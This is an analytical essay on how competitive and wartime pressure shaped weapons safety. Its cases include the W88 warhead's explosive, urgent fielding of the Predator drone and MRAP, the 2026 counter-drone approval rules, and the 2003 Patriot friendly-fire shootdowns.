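The Navy adopted the cheapest remedy, attaching the warheads to each Trident II only after the missile was in its launch tube, so that a dropped missile could no longer set them off. By July 1993 it had not made this change for the older Trident C4 missiles, which had the same ring of warheads and together carried far more of them.

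The Navy did not refit the missile. It estimated that a safer third stage would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion and take ten years, and that replacing the propellant in all three stages would cost $9 billion to $12 billion. It also maintained that the Trident already met every safety standard. Outside experts Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, judged that safer designs would have only minor operational effects, especially if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile. They estimated that the changes would require several billion dollars and a few nuclear tests. They calculated that a class 1.3 third stage would shrink the area in which submarines could patrol by 8% to 13%, but that removing one of the eight warheads would restore all the lost range.

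Another possibility was to use a safer design. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, suggested replacing the W88s with a smaller number of the Air Force's W87 warheads, or giving the W88 the nuclear components of another warhead then in development, which might need only one or two nuclear tests.

The government did neither, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) reported that submarine warheads still contained conventional explosive, even though each missile now carried only four or five warheads and had room for bulkier ones.

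### The same explosive again, and the next warhead

The W88's explosive eventually needed replacing. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W88, the Nuclear Weapons Council added this work in 2015 to an upgrade already under way. The council coordinates the Pentagon and the Department of Energy on warheads. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 9* put the cost at about $530 million. The laboratory replaced the old conventional explosive with new conventional explosive. The upgrade did improve safety in other ways, such as better protection against lightning. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the last upgraded warhead was completed that December.

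Kidder's report suggests why the W88 kept the same type of explosive. He warned that any change in a warhead's chemical explosive would require nuclear tests, perhaps many. Once the United States stopped testing, the 1983 decision was hard to reverse, even though the rivalry that had prompted it had eased.

The Navy's next chance to use insensitive explosive is the W93, a new submarine warhead. Los Alamos National Laboratory is designing it around nuclear components that the United States has already tested, and expects it to enter service in the mid-2030s. In 2020 experts told Physics Today that the W93 would probably use insensitive explosive. If it does, it will enter service about half a century after the Navy turned that option down.

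### Why the Air Force chose differently

The Air Force's W87 warhead entered the stockpile in 1986 for the land-based MX missile. Kidder graded warheads from A to D by their safety features. The W87 got an A because it had insensitive explosive, a fire-resistant pit and modern protection against accidental electrical firing. The W88 had only the electrical protection and got a C.

The Soviet threat cannot explain this difference by itself, because both services faced it. The services' habits cannot explain it either, because the Air Force was not consistently more careful. The Navy accepted insensitive explosive in its sea-launched cruise missile warhead, which entered the stockpile in 1984, while the Air Force's W78, of 1980, had conventional explosive and also got a C. The Air Force also kept one type of nuclear missile on alert bombers until June 1990, although experts had warned since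 1974 that a fire aboard could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

The two services had different experiences of accidents. Von Hippel noted that the only US warhead accidents to spread plutonium widely were the crashes of two Air Force bombers in 1966 and 1968. Those crashes might have made the Air Force keener on insensitive explosive, but they are a weak explanation for using it in a missile that sits in a silo.

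Missile size explains more of the Navy's choice. A submarine's launch tube limits both the length and the width of a missile, so each extra pound of explosive is a greater penalty for the Navy than for the Air Force. But the panel found that the Navy could have chosen either explosive for the Trident II. It contrasted the missile with nuclear artillery shells, whose narrow diameter made the penalty for using insensitive explosive very large. Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2023), a post on a naval history blog, says the Navy had a competing design with insensitive explosive and turned it down mainly because of the weight.

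The most likely explanation is that the size of the launch tube determined how much range or firepower the missile would lose with the safer explosive, and competition with the Soviet Union made that loss seem too great. Harvey thought the designers would have made different trade-offs if they had foreseen the end of the Cold War. This fits the claim that competition erodes a weapon's hidden safety while its visible performance holds up. But the mechanism differs from the multitask model, in which effort shifts away from safety work without the buyer noticing. Here the buyer made the choice itself, knowing the main trade-off but with little idea of how likely an accident was.

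### "No such accident has happened"

Defenders of the 1983 decision can point to the record. Kidder found no serious nuclear accident involving any US submarine missile, from the early Polaris onwards. In June 1991 a British minister told the House of Lords that all three members of the Drell panel had testified that the US stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991).

But by the rule of three, even 10,000 uneventful loadings would show only that the chance of disaster per loading is below about one in 3,300. The years since the Navy changed its loading procedure are also weak evidence that the original design was safe, because the change removed the risk of the most worrying accident.

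In 1964 a warhead fell 75 feet from a Minuteman missile, and its conventional explosive did not detonate. The warhead would have reached only about 47 miles per hour, roughly half the speed at which the panel expected such an explosive to go off. A fall alone is therefore unlikely to detonate a warhead, and the main danger on the Trident comes from the motor beside it. In September 1990, part of a Titan 4 rocket motor fell 100 feet at an Air Force base and caught fire. The accident shows that crews do drop rocket motors, but because this motor held class 1.3 propellant, it doesn't show how often a class 1.1 motor would detonate.

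The harm from an accident would also be limited. Harvey and Michalowski estimated that releasing ten kilograms of plutonium at one of the two Trident bases would cause between 20 and 3,000 extra cancer deaths over 30 years, and that cleaning up a contaminated city could cost billions of dollars. At assumed costs of $5 billion for an accident and $2 billion for a refit, and leaving aside the deaths, the refit would save money only if the chance of an accident over the missile's remaining life was above 40%. The true chance was surely far lower because the warheads were attached after loading, so the Navy's refusal to refit is easier to defend than its original choice.

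Harvey and Michalowski thought this kind of calculation left out the largest potential loss from an accident. In their view, public outrage could have ended the Trident programme, and with it the only US nuclear force on daily alert that they expected to survive a surprise attack.

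## Weapons fielded before review: the Predator drone and urgent wartime needs

The Navy chose the W88's explosive in 1983, years before a submarine carried the warhead. In wartime, by contrast, officials often send a weapon to the troops first and finish the safety work later. They face the most direct kind of competitive pressure, because the enemy is already killing people.

### How an urgent need becomes a weapon

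In the US military, the process starts with an urgent operational need, a formal request from forces in the field for something they lack. The Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (Instruction 5000.81, 2019) sets the rules. When a joint command makes the request, the Joint Staff confirms the need is real, and a Pentagon office called the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell assigns it to one of the services. A service can confirm its own units' requests.

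A programme manager then compares possible solutions and must consider the risk to the requesting commander if nothing effective arrives in time. A senior official, the milestone decision authority, chooses among them and asks whether the preferred one can reach the troops within two years, uses proven technology, needs no substantial development and can be bought at a fixed price. The official may allow exceptions to all four conditions. If the technology is too immature to meet the need within two years, the request should go through the ordinary budget process, but under Department of Defense policy a partial solution should not wait for that process.

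Programmes on this route usually do not need normal test plans, but they must still assess safety and performance. The official can field a weapon with known safety faults after consulting its users about which risks to accept. The users are then expected to develop tactics that reduce those risks. Within a year after the weapon is fielded, the military service responsible for it must appoint another official to review its performance and accident record, among other things. That official recommends whether to scrap it, keep it for the current conflict or turn it into a regular programme.

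This process forces officials to weigh known faults, but it does much less about undiscovered ones, because the list of accepted risks and the later accident record include only faults that have already been found.

### What an Army general signs for

*AR 700–142* (2013) set out the U.S. Army's own procedure for the last step, handing equipment to a unit, during the later years of the Afghan war. A full release certified that equipment was safe, worked as required and could be maintained, while an urgent release certified much less.

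| | Full release | Urgent release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety office confirms that all known hazards are removed or formally accepted | Equipment meets "minimum safety requirements", with a data sheet on known hazards |
| Performance | Testing follows an approved plan, and the equipment meets its requirements or the Army accepts the shortfall | Equipment meets minimal stated goals |
| Network and security certificates | Before release | Within a year of release |
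| Use | Within stated operating limits | Only in a set quantity, place and role |

The programme manager had to tell the receiving unit about every known hazard and limitation, and a general or civilian equivalent had to sign an acceptance. The Army also barred managers from using urgent releases to make up for schedule delays or avoid the normal rules.

The unit received a sheet on known hazards immediately, but the security certificate could come a year later. This matters for the claim that pressure erodes hidden safety first, because the rules themselves allowed a delay in checking resistance to misuse. Equipment under a conditional release, an intermediate category, needed a dated plan for correcting each shortfall within three years, but the documents required for an urgent release included no such plan.

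The Army has since loosened the ordinary procedure too. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, describes a policy that lets each programme choose the safety and support requirements relevant to its equipment, instead of requesting exemptions from a long checklist. The executives responsible for delivering equipment now also approve its release. McCallum, who leads this policy area for the Army, writes that its safety standards have not changed. In a six-month pilot with 26 programmes, including a control group, programmes reported less paperwork and faster decisions, and one drone programme delivered more than eight months sooner. The pilot was too short to show whether the new procedure lets more rare faults through.

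The Army's test command has also changed the safety releases that let soldiers use equipment still being tested. These releases used to expire on a set date and apply to one unit in one place. According to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, testers have removed restrictive language and now describe each hazard with and without precautions so that the commander can decide. Commanders now have better information about known hazards but fewer limits if the testers missed one.

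### Five years of war before the main test

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone that could circle for about a day and send back live video. It began as a technology demonstration, a project to show commanders what nearly finished technology could do. The Pentagon sent it to watch Bosnia in 1995, and a U.S. Air Force history lists further operations over Iraq from 1998 and Serbia in 1999. The drone's initial operational test, which checks whether ordinary crews can do the job with the equipment, did not begin until October 2000.

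In 2001 the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reported that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. Rain made the drone's communications less reliable and its estimates of a target's position less accurate, according to CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001), an opinion piece critical of the drone. Its pictures from 25,000 feet could be poor, so crews flew it lower, perhaps at 10,000 feet, where it was an easy target. The military had lost about 20 Predators by then, most of them over enemy territory, where an opponent could recover the wreckage.

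The test office also found that crews had adapted to well-known, unfixed flaws, for example by grounding the drones unless the weather was perfect (AccessWDUN). So the Predator's early years do not support the claim that pressure leaves visible reliability intact, because everyone could see that it crashed often and couldn't cope with rain.

The Predator was not exceptional in this. The test office (DOT&E) reported to Congress on 14 systems in the 2004 fiscal year, when the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. It found two ineffective but seven unsuitable, a category that covers reliability and ease of maintenance. The test director warned that more equipment was reaching troops despite failing on suitability. In the drone briefing *Perspectives on Acquisition, Test, and Early Fielding of UAV Systems*, Cook, who worked in the test office, blamed early fielding for forcing programmes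 to develop two systems at once, the immature one at war and the one they had meant to build. Cook added that the services' programme managers had avoided realistic tests of whole missions.

The Predator was still useful despite the verdict of unsuitable. Few alternatives could watch a road all day without risking a pilot, and a commander may reasonably prefer a drone that works in good weather to no drone at all. The war in Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, weeks after the critical report, and the Predator flew there armed with missiles that engineers had first test-fired from it that year. If the Air Force had waited for the drone to pass its test, it would have gone to war without the Predator. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air power think tank, credits the quick deployment to a small Air Force office called Big Safari and to leaders who defined the need clearly from their own operational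 experience.

### Fewer crashes, and an open video link

The Predator's visible reliability improved as crews flew it more. A Pentagon reliability study in 2003 put its rate of major accidents at 32 per 100,000 flight hours. According to Air Force statistics that the Washington Post published in 2014, the rate averaged 13.7 over the drone's first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009.

Some of the improvement may come from longer flights and a change in how the military counted accidents. Landings are dangerous, and a longer flight spreads the risk of one landing over more hours. The military also raised the damage threshold for a major accident from $1 million to $2 million at about the time the later period began. But the fall is too large for the new threshold to explain much of it, since a crash that destroyed a Predator, which cost several million dollars, counted under either rule. Pilots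 also gained experience and engineers improved the aircraft, and each crash gave them wreckage to examine and a financial loss that justified the work.

The Predator broadcast some of its video without encryption, a flaw that caused no crashes but let anyone nearby with a suitable receiver watch. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that US troops had found Predator video on captured militants' laptops in Iraq. The militants had used programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $26 and was designed for downloading satellite broadcasts. Officials told the newspaper that the Pentagon had known about the flaw since the Bosnian campaign in the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it.

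The unencrypted link did not affect the drone's ordinary performance, and it made the video easier to share with ground troops. From 2002 the Air Force gave troops receivers that picked up the video directly, so they could see over the next wall or hill. Encrypting the signal required changing the receivers as well as the aircraft, and sharing keys with everyone who needed the video. The feature that users valued most also made the system vulnerable to the enemy, as did the network connections that GAO auditors found in other weapons.

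Encrypting the transmissions took years even after the discovery. Wired reported in October 2012 that only 30% to 50% of US Predators and Reapers (the Predator's larger successor) had fully encrypted transmissions, and that the Air Force expected to finish in 2014. If it met that date, the weakness lasted for about 19 of the Predator's 23 years of service, from 1995 to 2018.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon's choice was wrong. Officials found no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone, and nobody has publicly tied a particular death or failed mission to the intercepted video. If the enemy learns only occasionally that a drone is watching, unencrypted video that reaches every patrol may be worth the risk. The mistake was to keep relying on a judgement about Bosnian gunmen in the 1990s after cheap satellite software had made it obsolete. Nothing in the drone's daily use prompted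 anybody to revisit that judgement.

### Why hidden faults outlast visible ones

The Predator fits the original claim poorly, but it fits the weaker version suggested by other hurried Pentagon programmes, in which developers repair visible defects while hidden ones remain. This version assumes only that people fix the faults they notice, and nothing about what developers neglect.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a rushed weapon enters service with ten visible faults and ten hidden ones. Each month, users have a 10% chance of finding and fixing each visible fault and a 0.5% chance for each hidden one. After five years (60 months), the expected number of visible faults is 10 × 0.9^60, or about 0.02, and the expected number of hidden faults is 10 × 0.995^60, or about 7.4.

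Suppose a review before fielding had caught 60% of the visible faults and 60% of the hidden ones, leaving four of each. Five years later, the reviewed weapon would have almost no visible faults, like the unreviewed one, but about 3.0 hidden faults instead of 7.4. Almost all of the review's lasting benefit would come from removing faults that users would not have found themselves. An official comparing the two weapons' service records would conclude that the review achieved nothing and feel justified in skipping the next one.

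The Predator is only one case, and it doesn't fit perfectly. Some visible flaws also lasted for years, since crews were still avoiding bad weather six years after Bosnia. Pentagon officials also knew about the flaw in the video link from early on, but had no pressing reason to fix it until the laptops turned up. But the same pattern appeared in the KC-46 tanker, whose crews complained about the camera on every refuelling flight, and in the weapons whose makers fixed one of 20 known security flaws. This evidence better supports the weaker claim. Under that claim, competitive pressure matters in a different way, because reviews are what a rushed programme is most likely to drop, and they are the main chance of catching a hidden fault before an enemy exploits it or it causes an accident.

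Regular programmes can also go a long time without complete testing. The Reaper, the Predator's successor, passed its main test in 2009 in the role of attacking known targets, but testers did not assess its other role, hunting for targets. DOT&E (2011) reported that testing was continuing without an applicable approved test plan, about two years after the Reaper had become a larger programme that needed a new plan.

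### The MRAP and the cost of waiting

The best argument for skipping reviews is the MRAP (mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle), a heavy truck with a V-shaped underside that deflects the blast of a buried bomb. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq made an urgent request for 1,169 of them because roadside bombs were killing troops in flat-bottomed Humvees. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the request had stalled in the Marine Corps bureaucracy. Defence Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's highest acquisition priority in May 2007, about 27 months after the request.

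The Pentagon then took risks a cautious buyer would avoid, ordering vehicles from several manufacturers and testing, producing and shipping them at the same time. It eventually bought more than 20,000. It could move this fast partly because the main technology was old, since southern African armies had used V-shaped hulls decades earlier.

The military had good reason to field mine-resistant (MRAP) vehicles quickly. USA Today reported in April 2007 that no Marines had died in more than 300 bomb attacks on such vehicles in Anbar province. By the rule of three, this record suggests that at most about 1% of attacks would cause a death, provided that later bombs resembled the earlier ones. Pentagon officials later credited the MRAP with saving as many as 40,000 lives, but that is hard to believe because it is more than seven times the number of Americans killed by enemy forces in Iraq and Afghanistan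 combined.

In 2012, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued that MRAPs were not worth their price. They compared deaths in Army units as the units' vehicles changed, and found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with medium-armoured ones saved lives, but replacing those with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths further. Units that received MRAPs may have driven them into more dangerous places, which would hide some of the benefit. The MRAP almost certainly saved many lives compared with an older Humvee, though probably far fewer than the official figure.

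The haste also created safety problems. The MRAP was tall and heavy, and rural roads in Iraq often ran along canals on soft banks. A military safety report recorded 66 MRAP accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, and almost 40 of them were rollovers. Five soldiers died in two vehicles that rolled into canals. The tall vehicles could also snag low power lines, putting crews at risk of electric shock.

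These hazards became visible within months, and the military responded by building simulators where crews practised escaping from an overturned vehicle and, from 2009, by buying a lighter MRAP with better suspension for Afghanistan. More testing might have revealed the rollover problem sooner, but even on a generous estimate it would have prevented far fewer deaths than the delay would have caused by keeping troops in Humvees.

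The MRAP also complicates the claim because the Pentagon rushed to buy it for a form of hidden safety, protection against buried bombs. The Humvee's weakness against these bombs did not show on American roads or in peacetime exercises. After the enemy exposed that weakness, competitive pressure produced a safer vehicle, while the slow process left soldiers exposed. Waiting for review is therefore not automatically the safe choice when the troops' existing equipment is also dangerous.

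### The counter-drone memoranda of 2026

The Pentagon now applies this reasoning to defending its own bases. Drones of unknown origin have been flying over American military sites in growing numbers, and in January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026) called for immediate attention to protecting the sites. The Pentagon acknowledged that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, founded in August 2025, coordinates the response.

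On 28 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems such as jammers and interceptors. Officials who review requests must treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) gives the main rules:

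- If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, whoever made it notifies the Secretary's office.
- An official who denies a request must write down the reason and send it to the task force.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information.
- A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
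- Officials should grant interim or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk.

The department also wants to shorten the security approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction mainly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

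Several of these rules are sensible. If the Marine Corps had been required to report after 30 days that it had not acted on the MRAP request, someone senior would have heard about it in 2005. Reviewing an identical system again with the same documents and methods is unlikely to find much. The task force will also collect technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures in one place, which could help a base learn about a fault that another base has already found. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety, and a separate agreement between federal agencies commits them to counter drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

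### When only the delay goes on record

When a reviewing official holds up a jammer to check whether it interferes with aircraft navigation, the delay generates a report that the task force reads. If the official approves the jammer and misses the interference, there is no report unless something goes wrong, perhaps years later when someone else has the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the department has put a strong incentive on the measurable part of the job, which competes for the official's time with finding hidden faults.

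Whether to delay a weapon for more testing depends on both the risk of waiting and the risk of fielding it with an undiscovered fault. In another invented example, a base faces a 0.5% chance per month of a drone attack that would do 100 units of damage, and a new system would stop half of such attacks. A month's delay then adds 0.5% × 0.5 × 100, or 0.25 units, of expected damage. If a month of extra testing has a 2% chance of finding and removing a fault that would otherwise do 40 units of damage, it prevents 0.8 units of expected damage, and the base should wait. If the chance of attack is 5% a month, as it might be close to a war, the delay adds 2.5 units and the base should not wait. An official who counts only the expected damage from delay would favour approval in both cases.

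Requiring tests to support a finding of low risk helps less than it appears to, because a system that causes no harm in 30 trials could still cause harm in about one use in ten. The rule against repeating reviews also depends on officials recognising a material change. On the 737 MAX, Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after it allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser about four times as far. A base could make a similar error if it moves a jammer closer to an airport and treats this as the same use.

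Hidden risk is hard to record because nobody can list faults they haven't found. But people can list the tests they skipped, and the Army's rules for urgent releases show that even a wartime process can require a general to sign for known hazards. If the counter-drone record listed each skipped test alongside each delay, the task force could see whether faults later appeared in the untested areas. Without such entries, a few years of faster approvals and no disaster would seem to prove that the reviews had been unnecessary, as in the example of the weapon with ten hidden faults.

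Outside scrutiny may not fill the gap soon. In April 2026 the inspector general announced an evaluation of how the services were following the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June the office changed the evaluation's objective and renamed it *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026), a title that refers to how well the systems work together.

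## Patriot missiles and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Anyone who fields a weapon to shoot down drones or missiles also has to trust it not to shoot down friendly aircraft. The US Army's Patriot, an air defence system made by Raytheon, can fire without a person approving the shot. It is probably the closest historical parallel to an autonomous weapon that fails in an unusual situation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries hit all nine Iraqi missiles they fired at but also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen.

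### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch the radar picture. A battalion command centre directs several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. The object might be an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range rocket that falls on its target from high up) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, including the battery's own.

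The classification also depends on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in 2003 used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean an enemy, a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

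Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, described the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, or prevent a launch by keeping the launchers on standby. But automatic mode gives them few chances to correct the computer's reasoning. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, is therefore reduced to a yes-or-no choice that the crew may have only seconds to make.

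Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army fielded it in 1984 with official guidance against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception. In 2003, crews had about 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of Iraqi rocket, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

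### A Tornado on its way home

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was at about 18,000 feet, descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply, so the crew fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

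The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, describes several coinciding faults. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check before the engines started, but it probably lost power later without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, though these would have helped only if the transponder could still answer in that mode. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay and could not see the wider air picture. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world, instead of those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

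The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. The board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. American investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

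### A missile that wasn't there

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, because they wanted a second look before any launch.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for them. Each report made the other crews more confident. But the batteries were using the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

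The officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired, and the missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the operators could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, relied partly on unnamed Army sources.

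Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how this could happen. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from a second radar bounces off the same aircraft and arrives a tenth of a millisecond after that echo, the first radar places a false target about 15 kilometres further away (300,000 km per second × 0.0001 seconds ÷ 2). Because the radar is looking upward, the false target also appears higher than the aircraft. A series of these false targets can look like a falling missile.

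IFF could not identify this false target as friendly, because no aircraft was there to reply. The command centre's screen showed a second target, apparently White's wingman, as "unknown", so IFF had not identified that aircraft as friendly either. Hawley thinks the Patriot missile, using its own seeker in the last stage of flight, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

### The Army's earlier warnings

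The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. This did not surprise the panel, because the same problem had appeared in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that the fault "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

There had been other warnings. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and again in simulated engagements in April 2002. Hawley found that the computer had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could.

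The false missile tracks weren't new either. According to an internal Army document that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs's team saw false missiles appear on screens in Kuwait, and an officer there wrote daily reports about them. Shortly before the war, a Raytheon employee ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" after a Navy F/A-18 had appeared as a missile.

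This makes the Patriot an awkward example of a hidden safety property. Tests and exercises revealed the danger, as Boeing's simulator sessions had with MCAS. But the danger had little effect on the result the Army most wanted to show, that the Patriot could hit ballistic missiles.

### What the Army wanted to prove after 1991

The Army had reason to care about hitting missiles. It had claimed near-perfect success against Scuds in 1991, but a year later congressional auditors found strong evidence for only about 9% of the reported interceptions. It then developed the PAC-3, a new Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. Riggs put the cost of the upgraded Patriot system at $3 billion. That figure isn't broken down by purpose, so it doesn't by itself show that the Army underfunded identification.

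After the 2003 results, the chief of staff of the command that ran the Army's air defences in Iraq wrote that "critics concerns over Patriot lethality should be forever silenced". Riggs noted that the Army's published war record did not mention the hundreds of false missile tracks.

The Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 was good but had limits. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriots engaged nine. Many of the others were out of range or not threatening, but Patriots did not shoot down any cruise missiles. The PAC-3 had destroyed its target in only two of seven operational tests, according to *Patriot-Plane Postmortem* (2003), and most of the successful interceptions in Iraq came from the older PAC-2. Patriot radars also kept malfunctioning in the desert until two days before the invasion. Visible reliability was therefore poor before the war and good during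 it, which only partly fits the claim that it survives while hidden safety erodes.

### Crews trained to trust the computer

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army instead cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. By 2003, the Patriot force's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An Army board of inquiry later criticised the training as "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

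Better training might not be enough. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch after the war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated weapon supervised by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

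However, some crews overruled the computer. Riggs's sources told him that another battery, about 100 miles south of the one that shot down White, was ordered to fire when the F/A-18 flown by White's wingman also appeared as a missile. Its officers had more time, checked the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery involved in White's death saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its command centre and had permission to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. These accounts suggest that crews can supervise an automatic weapon if they have time and a reason to doubt it, whereas the crews that fired had little of either.

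### Changes after the shootdowns

The Air Force, which controls the airspace, barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but often left too little time to stop ballistic missiles. Hawley thought it lucky that Iraq fired no more of them at Patriot units. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents a launch until an operator explicitly consents, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Instructors began teaching crews how to question the computer's classification. The British recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the transponder could fail.

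Other repairs stalled. In a 2006 test of new software meant to address the problems seen in Iraq, conditions that could lead crews to fire on friendly aircraft were still common, and some crews fired on simulated friendly aircraft. Those who requested the software's release to the troops mostly ignored these results. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script, and that training had not become much longer.

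Three deaths and several investigations had made the Patriot's weakness highly visible. The Army added a new control, which engineers could build once and install everywhere, but made much less progress on crew expertise, which takes years to develop and is hard to measure. This is evidence against the idea that buyers fix faults once they become visible.

### Was a crowded sky to blame, or a rival?

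One objection is that the situation in Iraq was rare. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British ministry referred to "unique circumstances" in the Tornado case. If every sortie carried that risk, an exercise with 1,000 sorties would have a 95% chance of passing without a shootdown.

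The large number of friendly aircraft also made a small error rate look worse. Patriots fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles at the defended areas and the crews had made the same two errors, mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require the kind of automation that worked badly for the crews in Iraq.

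But the Army should have expected many friendly aircraft, since the United States had also controlled the air in 1991. Hawley heard reports of near misses from that war. Exercises had also revealed the fault, so it was probably more common than the two shootdowns suggest. Friendly aircraft near air defences remain at risk. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reported that investigators partly blamed a lack of joint training.

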